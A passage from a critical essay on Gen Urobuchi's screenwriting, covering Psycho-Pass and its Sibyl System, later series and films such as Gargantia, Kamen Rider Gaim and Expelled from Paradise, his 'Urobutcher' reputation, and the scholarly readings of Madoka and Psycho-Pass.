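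The SF Encyclopedia entry on *Psycho-Pass* calls the American novelist Philip K. Dick a major influence, especially for the idea of arresting people before they commit a crime. In Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956), three clairvoyants foresee murders, and the police lock up the future murderers. The Sibyl System in *Psycho-Pass* instead measures people's present state of mind to infer how dangerous they are, without foreseeing particular crimes.

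Scanners in streets and buildings take the readings, which Sibyl turns into a profile called a psycho-pass. The profile includes a colour that people anxiously try to keep clear and a number called the Crime Coefficient. Sibyl also uses its assessments to decide which careers are open to each citizen. Someone whose number gets too high becomes a "latent criminal" and faces therapy or imprisonment, whether or not they have committed a crime. A few latent criminals work for the police as Enforcers, hunting others under the supervision of Inspectors, whose scores are still good.

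The police carry a gun called a Dominator, which takes a new reading of whoever the officer aims at. If the reading is below 100, the trigger locks. From 100 to 299, the gun paralyses the target, and from 300 it kills. The officer can choose not to fire, but the reading determines how much force the gun uses.

In the first episode, Sibyl's rules nearly get a crime victim killed. Akane Tsunemori, a new Inspector, helps to rescue a kidnapped woman who is so terrified that her own number has risen past the lethal threshold. The Enforcer Shinya Kougami is about to shoot the woman, as Sibyl requires, but Akane paralyses him and talks to the woman until her number falls, which takes only minutes.

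Shogo Makishima, the main villain, exposes the opposite error. He can murder people without his number rising. He cuts the throat of Akane's friend while Akane aims a Dominator at him, and the trigger stays locked. Makishima also helps others commit murder. Sibyl has shut these people out of the life they wanted, and he gives some of them helmets that copy bystanders' readings, so the scanners register an attacker as a peaceful citizen. Riots follow in a city whose residents have forgotten how to protect themselves from one another.

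The system turns out to be a computer built around the brains of people like Makishima, whom the series calls "criminally asymptomatic" because the scanners can't detect their criminality. The brains argue that a judge should be detached from ordinary feeling, and that Sibyl removes another blind spot each time it absorbs someone it can't judge. They invite Makishima to join. He refuses and escapes, because he would rather take part in life than referee it. He then plans to destroy the automated grain farms that feed the country.

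### Why Akane protects the law

Sibyl reveals its secret to Akane, expecting her to agree that society can't do without Sibyl. She partly agrees, because the riots have shown her what happens when people lose faith in the system, and she fears that publishing the truth would get many people killed. So she keeps the secret and stays in the police, but she doesn't accept that Sibyl's usefulness makes it just.

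Akane also disagrees with Kougami, who has left the police to kill Makishima because he thinks no court can convict a man whose number stays low. She wants Makishima arrested alive. She argues that "the law doesn't protect people, people protect the law". In her view, generations of people who hated wrongdoing built up the law, and it lasts only as long as others choose to follow it. If Kougami kills a man because the law has failed, she thinks he will weaken it further. Sibyl takes the opposite view, that people are safe because the system looks after them. Kougami kills Makishima anyway. Akane tells the brains that someone will eventually switch them off, then goes back to work.

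Her position has a weakness, because in her country the law is largely whatever Sibyl decides. By keeping quiet she protects the brains as well as the public, and she can't say when society will be ready to do without them. The SF Encyclopedia entry describes the difficulty well when it calls Makishima's arguments for destroying the system sound but his methods despicable. This is close to the balance between good and evil that Urobuchi told Kemps he aims for.

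When Kemps asked how Makishima would feel in the real world, Urobuchi said he thought Makishima would find happiness and freedom there. He explained Makishima's sense of being out of place by saying that "fear" in the world was "one of the most important themes" of *Psycho-Pass*.

In a remark that Clements quotes, Urobuchi described Sibyl's society as "a utopia where people become happy by putting a lid on knowledge". He said that intelligent people don't fit in there, and that those who devote themselves to knowledge end up as criminals or dropouts. The plot mostly supports this. Sibyl censors the history that people can read online, and Kougami's crime coefficient rose after he tried too hard to understand a killer. Akane, who had outstanding exam results, is the exception. She learns the worst secret in the country without her colour clouding, so the series treats happiness and knowledge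 as less incompatible than Urobuchi's remark suggests.

In 2014, a Japanese broadcaster dropped a repeat of one Psycho-Pass episode after a real murder. Urobuchi told Kemps that he wasn't very concerned and didn't think he should avoid such material for fear of copycats.

### A second season written towards his film

Urobuchi has no script credits on the eleven episodes of *Psycho-Pass 2* (2014), which a different studio, Tatsunoko Production, animated. He is credited with the story concept and with supervising the planning. The novelist Tow Ubukata led the writing. In *Tow Ubukata*, Ubukata told Chapman and Nelkin that he already had the scripts of the first season and of the film that would follow the second, so his work was "all about filling in the blanks" between them.

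The film included two Enforcers whom viewers had never met, and Ubukata had to work out who they were. It also had a young Inspector, Mika Shimotsuki, on bad terms with Akane, so he couldn't let them become friends. Urobuchi had faced much the same problem with *Fate/Zero*, but now another writer was working towards an ending that Urobuchi had helped to set. Ubukata met with Urobuchi, Shiotani and the producers, and time was so short that he was still rewriting scripts during the voice recordings. Urobuchi therefore influenced the season, even though he wrote none of its scripts or dialogue.

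Ubukata's main addition was Kirito Kamui, a crash survivor whom surgeons rebuilt from the bodies of other victims. The scanners can't read him as one person. Sibyl is also made of many people, so his case raises the question of whether it can judge itself. Ubukata was pleased that Akane forces the system to evolve.

Urobuchi returned with Fukami to write *Psycho-Pass: The Movie* (2015), in which Japan tries out Sibyl in a South-East Asian dictatorship. Clements reports that the two writers welcomed the chance to show an idea that almost makes sense in orderly Japan going wrong in a country full of guns. They share the writing credit, but at least two of the film's features began as other people's requests. Motohiro told the writers to make the cast speak English for part of the film, even in the Japanese version, and wanted a mystery in the first act because he thought people won't sit still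 for two hours without one. Shiotani trained with a company that stages military re-enactments and asked what films usually leave out. They told him that hardly anyone shows the wounded getting treatment, so he put that in.

### Series that other writers continued

*Gargantia on the Verdurous Planet* begins with Ledo, a soldier from a war in space, landing on an Earth that is almost entirely ocean. He joins a fleet of scavengers and slowly learns to live without orders, advised by Chamber, his artificially intelligent combat machine. In the last episode, one of the two that Urobuchi scripted, Ledo and Chamber fight Striker, a similar machine that has set itself up as a god over another fleet. Chamber argues that its duty is to help people think and decide, and that those who hand all their decisions to Striker have given up what makes them human. The same argument applies to a society like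 Sibyl's. Chamber then ejects Ledo to safety and destroys itself along with Striker.

Urobuchi tried to become a light novelist before he wrote games. In Tokyo Otaku Mode's *Interview with Gen Urobuchi*, given to promote *Gargantia*, he says publishers showed no interest in the novels he sent them, and he took a job at a design company instead.

*Aldnoah.Zero* reunited him with Ei Aoki, the director of the *Fate/Zero* anime. In the series, descendants of settlers on Mars have founded an empire using ancient alien technology. When assassins attack their princess during a peace visit to Earth, the empire's knights use the attack as an excuse to invade. Urobuchi devised the concept and wrote the first three episodes, and Katsuhiko Takayama took over as head writer.

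The third episode is a good example of how Urobuchi sets up a fight. A Martian machine has a barrier that absorbs everything that touches it, including light. The schoolboy Inaho reasons that the pilot would be blind unless he received pictures from outside, so the barrier must have a gap to let the signal in. He tips the machine into water, sees where the water isn't vanishing, and attacks there.

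The usual complaint about the series is that it got worse after this opening. At the end of the first season, a Martian count shoots the princess, and Slaine, another young man, shoots Inaho in the head. Both victims are alive in the second season. The shootings look like typical Urobuchi, but he didn't write that script, and it's unclear from his credit as original creator whether he planned either the shootings or the survivals.

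### Superheroes, puppets and Godzilla

*Kamen Rider Gaim* is part of Toei's long-running children's *tokusatsu* franchise (live-action drama with special effects and costumed heroes), which airs on Sunday mornings. Its young heroes wear armour themed on fruit and samurai. The fruit comes from an alien forest that is overrunning the Earth. A powerful company has calculated that it can save only a billion people and plans to kill the rest, a trade-off like those Kiritsugu makes in *Fate/Zero*. The hero, Kouta, refuses to accept it, and he eventually gains godlike power and takes the forest to another planet. Urobuchi scripted all but three episodes. One of those three is the last, an epilogue set after the main story.

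Urobuchi had just written 44 episodes of a single series when Kemps asked him what his own "forbidden fruit" would be, meaning the kind of power that would tempt him. He chose the strength to trust his own convictions, because he always works with other people and their influence makes him doubt his ideas.

*Thunderbolt Fantasy* gave Urobuchi more control. He created the series, supervised it and wrote every episode of its four seasons, as well as three films, the last of which came out in February 2025. It was performed and filmed by Pili, a company that makes television dramas with elaborate glove puppets, and has Japanese and Taiwanese versions. Urobuchi came across a Pili display in 2014, when he was a guest at a convention in Taiwan, and took a full set of the company's shows home to lend to colleagues. Fans of his on Pili's staff heard of his interest and were looking for a way to reach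 him, and the two sides contacted each other within a day.

The partners wanted a straightforward story for people who had never watched puppets. A clan of villains hunts Dan Fei, the guardian of a sacred sword, who gets help from a gruff wanderer, Shang Bu Huan, and a charming stranger, Lin Xue Ya. Lin turns out to be a thief who likes to rob villains of their pride. At the climax of the first season, he humiliates the clan's leader by proving the better swordsman. The leader then breaks the sacred sword out of spite, which releases the demon sealed by it. The series returns to the *wuxia* of *Kikokugai*, with a lighter touch and many more jokes. Its main drawback for newcomers is that the puppets' faces barely move, while the plot quickly introduces many characters with long names and titles.

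The three *Godzilla* films that Polygon Pictures made in 2017 and 2018 had a much cooler reception. Humanity abandons the Earth to Godzilla, fails to find another home and returns after some twenty years aboard ship, while about 20,000 years have passed on Earth. Haruo Sakaki leads the attempt to retake the planet. Two alien peoples who travel with the humans each offer him a way to win. One wants people to merge with Mechagodzilla, a living metal city. The other worships the monster Ghidorah and regards extinction as a blessing. Haruo rejects both offers and flies the last working war machine into Godzilla so that nobody can start the cycle again.

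Kobun Shizuno and Hiroyuki Seshita directed the trilogy. The fan encyclopedia Wikizilla credits Urobuchi with the story and scripts for all three films, but he shared the overall planning with Sadayuki Murai, and the second script with Murai and Tetsuya Yamada. Critics and fans mostly objected to the long debates in dark rooms and to a Godzilla who hardly moves. The debates are the part most likely to be Urobuchi's, since their opposed philosophies resemble those in *Fate/Zero* and *Psycho-Pass*. But in those series, viewers had time to get to know the characters who were arguing.

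His other recent work is more scattered. He has a script credit on *Bubble* (2022), a film by *Death Note* and *Attack on Titan* director Tetsurō Araki about a flooded Tokyo where gravity has gone wrong. For *Revenger* (2023), about hired killers in nineteenth-century Nagasaki, he was head writer and scripted seven of the twelve episodes. He returned to games with *Rusty Rabbit* (2025), whose hero is a middle-aged rabbit with a digging machine. He is also head writer of *Ghost of Tsushima: Legends*, an anime based on a samurai video game, which its makers have delayed to 2028.

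### *Expelled from Paradise* and its sequel

In *Expelled from Paradise* (2014), which Seiji Mizushima directed, most of humanity has given up physical bodies and lives as data in a virtual world called Deva. Its rulers allot computing memory to citizens based on how useful they are. Angela Balzac, a security agent, takes on a body and goes down to the ruined Earth to find a hacker called Frontier Setter. She works with Dingo, a local man who prefers rock music and real food to anything Deva can offer.

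Frontier Setter turns out to be a machine that people built long ago to manage the construction of a starship. They abandoned the project, but it carried on, and over many years of maintaining and improving itself it became self-aware. Its only reason for breaking into Deva was to ask whether anyone wanted to come along. Angela reports that it is harmless, but her superiors order her to destroy it because they can't control it. When she refuses, they imprison her, and Frontier Setter gets her out. She and Dingo hold off Deva's forces until the ship can leave. Nobody has volunteered to go, so the machine sets off alone, carrying on an ambition that humans gave up.

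Sibyl, which is made of human brains, treats people as readings, whereas Frontier Setter, a machine with no human parts, asks for volunteers and accepts it when nobody comes. In both stories the threat is a system that ranks people and won't let them leave, and a self-aware machine may or may not be part of it. Urobuchi has no widely known public position on AI risk or policy, and since he gives even his villains sound arguments, he could have written Frontier Setter while holding almost any view on the subject.

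Mizushima and Urobuchi returned as director and writer for the sequel, *Expelled from Paradise: Resonance from the Heart*, which opened in Japan on 13 November 2026. Kinema Junpo Web's *「楽園追放 心のレゾナンス」新PV公開、新キャラクター“ぺネム”役は諸星すみれ* (2026) outlines the premise. After the first film, some of Deva's agents desert, steal hardware that stores people's personal data and hide on Earth. Deva comes to regard them as a threat called the Fallen, and a new agent, Gabriel, leads the hunt for them.

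The critic Hinataka reports divided reactions in *『楽園追放 心のレゾナンス』レビュー* (2026) and asks whether it was right to put Angela, the heroine of the first film, in a position close to a villain's. The review includes a glossary of terms that the film barely explains. In the Sokoani podcast episode *「楽園追放 心のレゾナンス」 #966* (2026), the hosts wondered whether the first film was "light" science fiction and the sequel "dark". They discussed AI and free will through two of the new characters, Raguel and Penem, and used the novelisation to fill in the ending.

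Hinataka reads the sequel as a defence of people's subjective feelings about AI, and suggests that it may have the Urobuchi touch that viewers had hoped for in the *Madoka* film *Walpurgisnacht: Rising*. The two may differ partly because other people changed Urobuchi's script for the film.

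## Themes and reputation: awards, critics and scholars

Urobuchi has won three prizes for screenwriting. He won a Newtype Anime Award in 2011 and a Tokyo Anime Award in 2012 for *Madoka Magica*, and a second Newtype award in 2015 for *Psycho-Pass: The Movie*, which he co-wrote.

People who vote on a screenplay prize judge the finished work and can't easily tell which ideas were the writer's. In 2011 Newtype gave *Madoka* twelve awards, including those for direction, character design, art and sound, so its voters liked nearly every aspect of the series. *Fate/Zero* won at the same awards in 2012, though Urobuchi had scripted none of it. The jury that gave *Madoka* the 2011 grand prize for animation at the Japan Media Arts Festival commented more specifically on the writing, praising an "ingenious magical scenario".

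The first *Madoka* Blu-ray went on sale on 27 April 2011 and sold 53,000 copies in a week. Each later volume sold more than 50,000 in its first week, and by October 2012 total disc sales had passed 600,000, a very high figure for a late-night programme. The March earthquake had delayed the last episodes, which aired only five days before the first disc came out. Most buyers therefore already knew what happened to the girls, so surprise doesn't explain why so many paid to see the series again, though it may explain why people talked about it.

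The sequel's takings are weaker evidence about the writing. Nakase (2026) reported in *「劇場版まどマギ〈ワルプルギスの廻天〉」興収21億円を突破！* that *Walpurgisnacht: Rising* took 1 billion yen in its first four days. By 23 September 2026 it had sold 1.2 million tickets and taken 2.1 billion yen, passing the 2.08 billion of *Rebellion* to become the highest-grossing film in the series. That lead is only about 1 percent, and ticket prices have risen since 2013, so the new film had not necessarily drawn a bigger audience by then. Many people must also have bought tickets because they had loved the series for fifteen years, before they knew anything about the new script.

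Katsuyuki Motohiro, who later supervised *Psycho-Pass*, provides better evidence of Urobuchi's standing as a writer. He watched *Madoka* because people told him it surpassed *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, the celebrated giant-robot series of the 1990s. Amazed that anyone could write such a thing, he studied Urobuchi's other work and then asked him to write a crime series.

### Recurring themes

Idealists in Urobuchi's stories often suffer because of their ideals. In *Fate/Zero*, three Servants who were once kings drink together and explain what they want from the Grail. Saber wants to undo the fall of Britain, for which she blames herself. Iskander, who is Alexander the Great, is appalled and tells her that she saved her people without ever leading them. Later she discovers that the mad knight who keeps attacking her is Lancelot. He had betrayed her and longed for punishment, but she nobly forgave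 him, which drove him mad. She has to kill him, and ends the Grail War surer than ever that she should not have been king.

Characters also accept bargains without knowing all the terms. In *Madoka*, Kyoko wished for people to listen to her father, a preacher whom everyone ignored. Kyubey gave her exactly what she asked for, and her father's church filled up. When he found out why, he called her a witch, took to drink, and killed his wife, his younger daughter and himself. Kyoko decided never to use her magic for anyone else again, but eventually did so for Sayaka.

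A third recurring figure is the person, machine or alien who weighs individual lives against a greater good. Kyubey defends his species to Madoka by comparing its treatment of humans with farming. He says people breed, protect and kill animals, whereas his species recognises humans as thinking beings and bargains with them. He adds that humanity would still be living in caves without these contracts.

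Urobuchi's heroes respond to this kind of calculation in different ways. Kiritsugu follows it and hates himself, Akane tolerates it for now, and Kouta in *Kamen Rider Gaim* rejects it. The characters who make the calculation usually have their facts right, and the heroes who defeat them find an option they left out. Madoka and Kouta both need godlike power to do this. Their endings are satisfying but don't help much with the original question, because people who really have to choose between two groups don't have that power.

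### "Urobutcher"

English-speaking fans call Urobuchi "Urobutcher". In April 2015 a student collector recorded the nickname from a 22-year-old Canadian fan for *From Urobuchi to “Urobutcher”*, an entry in the USC Digital Folklore Archives. The entry traces the nickname to the character deaths in *Madoka*, which shocked foreign viewers who had expected a cheerful show, and describes its tone as half admiration and half mock resentment. Fans also used the nickname as a verb, saying that a character who died especially tragically had been "urobutchered".

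The collector thought only Western fans would get the pun, because it mixes English and Japanese. However, Urobuchi's handle on X is *butch_gen*. The handle may simply play on the end of his surname, but he almost certainly noticed the English word.

The fan encyclopedia Wikizilla attributes the nickname to his "dark and nihilistic themes", gore and brutal deaths of main characters. His stories do contain such deaths, but the nickname encourages people to credit him with any shocking death, including the shootings in *Aldnoah.Zero* that another writer scripted. It also leaves out what happens after the deaths. Mami's death in *Madoka* is probably the most famous he has written, but Madoka's wish undoes it, and Mami and Kyoko are both alive in the new world.

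### Nihilist or moralist?

There is a case for calling Urobuchi a nihilist even apart from how many of his characters die, because in much of his work the universe itself seems hostile to people. Just before Sayaka turns into a witch, she concludes that hope and despair always cancel out, and that she has cursed someone for every person she saved. Every ending of *Saya no Uta* is terrible for somebody. *Rebellion* undoes the one great hopeful ending he had written. He also plans his shocks carefully. *Magical Girl Martyrs* (James, 2017) opens with Mami's death as the moment that hooks viewers, and the team had spent three episodes preparing it.

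On the other reading, he is a moralist who tests his characters' beliefs because a belief means little until it has been seriously challenged. He gives the challengers good arguments and puts the believers through terrible events. Waver's survival in *Fate/Zero* suggests that Urobuchi is interested in more than cruelty. Waver, a timid student, watches Gilgamesh, the strongest of the Servants, kill Iskander, whom Waver has come to regard as his king. When Gilgamesh asks whether he will avenge Iskander, Waver, shaking with fear, replies that his king ordered him to live. Gilgamesh approves of his loyalty and walks away.

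Urobuchi's 2014 remark to Kemps that good and evil "need to be on even ground" fits neither reading perfectly, because a nihilist or a simple moralist would decide in advance whether good wins. But he was describing how to make a story compelling, and a writer can want an open contest for suspense without having any theory about the world.

The endings are a better test. Those of *Fate/Zero* and *Walpurgisnacht: Rising* are poor evidence, because Nasu had fixed the first and colleagues revised the second. These are stories whose main endings Urobuchi scripted himself:

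| Story | What the hero still believes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| *Madoka Magica* | It is never wrong to hope | Madoka stops existing as a person |
| *Psycho-Pass*, first season | The law is worth protecting | Akane must keep Sibyl's secret |
| *Gargantia* | People should decide for themselves | Ledo loses Chamber |
| *Kamen Rider Gaim* | Nobody has to be sacrificed | Kouta gives up being human and leaves Earth |
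| *Expelled from Paradise* | Frontier Setter deserved to go free | Angela loses her home in Deva |
| *Godzilla* trilogy | The cycle of destruction must stop | Haruo kills himself |

The hero's belief survives in all six, which is hard to reconcile with nihilism. But the sacrifice is always great, and in three of the six the hero does not go on living as a human being.

*Rebellion* also complicates the moralist reading. Homura's love for Madoka survives everything, and it leads her to override Madoka's own choice. k.onodera's (2026) review of the latest film, *『劇場版 魔法少女まどか☆マギカ〈ワルプルギスの廻天〉』徹底考察*, describes this as a purely personal objection to Madoka's reasoned self-sacrifice. The critic finds the result moving, though one could call it an unhappy ending. Urobuchi often lets convictions survive, but that doesn't prove them right. Fuminori's devotion to Saya also survives in the ending where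 it destroys the human race.

### Lectures and suffering girls

Critics of the *Godzilla* films disliked their long debates, and the same complaint could apply to *Psycho-Pass*, where murderers and policemen quote philosophers to each other. One defence is that the quotations matter to the story. Sanchez (2018), in *Psychiatric Disability, the Human Monster, and the World of Psycho-Pass*, calls the philosophical debates and allusions crucial to the plot and thinks explaining them all would require a separate study. This defence works well for Makishima, who uses books to decide whether other people are worth his attention, but is less convincing when two detectives explain to each other something they must both already know.

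Kyubey's lectures are easier to defend. He is trying to persuade a frightened girl to sign a contract, so the viewer has to watch for what he leaves out. Michael Pementel, writing for the horror site Bloody Disgusting, called the pace at which *Madoka* reveals its twists one of its best qualities.

The complaint about cruelty to young heroines is more serious. James, then an undergraduate at the University of Oregon, made it in a close reading of *Madoka*, arguing that the series treats impurity as monstrous but makes it almost impossible to avoid, so that a girl can stay pure only by being completely passive. Much in the plot supports her argument. Sayaka's gem darkens as she grows jealous and angry, and even after Madoka's wish, girls vanish rather than learn to live with such feelings.

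Feminist critics have also defended the series. An essay excerpted in Bitch Flicks' *feminism in television* compares Kyubey's offer with the real-life promise that any girl can be a princess, and calls both a trap. On this view, the cruelty comes from the system the story attacks. On the same site, Abely, in *‘Puella Magi Madoka Magica,’ Declaration Feminism*, values the series for its hope, its friendship and the love he sees between its girls. A reader commenting on *Fight Like a Girl* (2016), an essay in the online journal Flow, argued that Madoka's wish restores innocence and hope as virtues, after the old rules had made them look like naive mistakes. *Madoka* also won the Sisterhood Prize at Japan's Sense of Gender Awards, which honour science fiction and fantasy that explore gender.

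These replies show that the series condemns what happens to the girls, but they don't fully answer James, whose point is about which girls the story rewards. The best counterexample is Homura in *Rebellion*. Her gem is as dark as it can get, she calls herself a demon, and she is the most active person in the film. Whether the film approves of her is debatable, but it certainly doesn't teach her to be passive.

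### What scholars have made of *Psycho-Pass* and *Madoka*

Sanchez, writing in a journal of the University of the Philippines, approaches *Psycho-Pass* through disability studies. That field distinguishes a medical model, in which the problem lies in a person's defect, from a social model, in which society disables people by how it treats them. She also draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that psychiatry gained its authority partly by presenting madness as a danger to the public. Sibyl likewise uses numerical readings to present people as dangerous. It locked up the Enforcer Shusei Kagari when he was five because of a scan. Another Enforcer, the musician Yayoi Kunizuka, was not allowed her guitar in confinement, and such treatment can make people's readings worse. By contrast, two policemen who each lose an arm get mechanical replacements and go back to work.

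Sanchez mainly argues that *Psycho-Pass* sets different ideas of the general welfare against each other, through Sibyl, Makishima and Akane, whereas *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and "The Minority Report" treat individual freedom as the highest good. This reading fits the first season well, since Akane never decides that freedom is worth any number of deaths.

Siddiqui's *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass* (2026) treats the whole franchise as a text about law. He argues that law and technology are both meant to predict and order people's behaviour, and that Sibyl combines them by judging a person's entire life from data. He compares this with predictive policing today. He also notices a self-fulfilling effect, in which people Sibyl labels latent criminals feel they have nothing left to lose and commit crimes. But he finds a "sliver of autonomy" in the choices the system leaves to its officers.

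Siddiqui's article is a good guide to *Psycho-Pass* but a less reliable one to Urobuchi, because much of its evidence comes from seasons he didn't write. Siddiqui's best example of holding an algorithm to account is Kamui, Tow Ubukata's villain in the second season, who gets a Dominator pointed at Sibyl. Another comes from the end of the third season's story, when an Inspector refuses Sibyl's order to kill a criminal and insists on the criminal's right to atone.

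*Totalitarian Algorithms and Algorithmic Totalitarianism in George Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four* (Hamrouni, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Szeged in Hungary, compares the novel with the anime *Psycho-Pass* feature by feature. Orwell's telescreens correspond to Sibyl's scanners, public executions to the Dominators, and Winston's rebellion to Makishima's. A chapter on space covers the blind spots where people can escape the system, such as the city's abandoned zones. Hamrouni thinks that readers now tend to dismiss Orwell's warning as fiction, and that moving pictures can make them feel like witnesses again.

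Siddiqui follows the scholar Daniel Hourigan in doubting that Sibyl's Japan is a traditional dystopia, because most people there can shop, enjoy themselves and at least appear happy. I think this seriously weakens the comparison with Orwell, whose Party has no interest in making anyone happy.

Hamrouni also calls the abuse of science and technology Urobuchi's most prominent theme. This description fits *Psycho-Pass* but not his work as a whole. The Grail is magical, and the machines Chamber and Frontier Setter are among the most decent characters he has written.

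The three scholars don't agree on whose work they are studying. In their notes, Sanchez cites the episodes under Urobuchi's name and Siddiqui cites them under the name of the director, Shiotani. Hamrouni calls the series "Gen Urobuchi's Anime" in the full title.

In *Shoujo Versus Seinen?* (works for girls versus works for young men), Butler (2018) compares the audience that *Madoka* seems to address with the people who actually watched it. She argues that the series upsets common assumptions about what viewers of a given age or sex can enjoy. Its broadcast history supports her, since it aired late at night in Japan but on a children's channel in Australia. Other scholars compare the peace that Madoka gives the other girls with the paradise of Pure Land Buddhism.

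### Japanese critics on *Walpurgisnacht: Rising*

Two substantial Japanese reviews of *Rebellion* appeared about a fortnight after its release. k.onodera finds the film hard to follow, like its predecessors, and spends much of the review placing the series in context. *Madoka* shows girls suffering so that the rest of the world can prosper, which the critic takes as a comment on both anime and society. Two earlier magical-girl stories, *Minky Momo* and *Sailor Moon*, had also ended on a cosmic scale. *Rebellion* owes a good deal to Mamoru Oshii's *Urusei Yatsura 2: Beautiful Dreamer* (1984), in which people slowly realise that their town is fake.

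Ryota Fujitsu is more concerned about where the story can go. In *「魔法少女まどか☆マギカ〈ワルプルギスの廻天〉」は大胆な続編？* (Fujitsu, 2026), he praises the film's dense, unrealistic images and is rather touched that such large crowds sit and concentrate on them. He compares the series to a house that keeps getting extensions, because each new world encloses the previous one. The characters fight over who gets to rewrite the world. *Rebellion* was the first round and the new film is the second, and its ending leaves room for a third. Fujitsu warns that if this continues, anything will become possible and the story will lose its urgency. He suggests letting the girls, who have been in middle school since 2011, finally grow up.

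His warning applies especially to a writer like Urobuchi. Sayaka's story is painful because nobody can change the terms of her contract. If the next person to seize power can rewrite those terms, a bad bargain is only a temporary problem.
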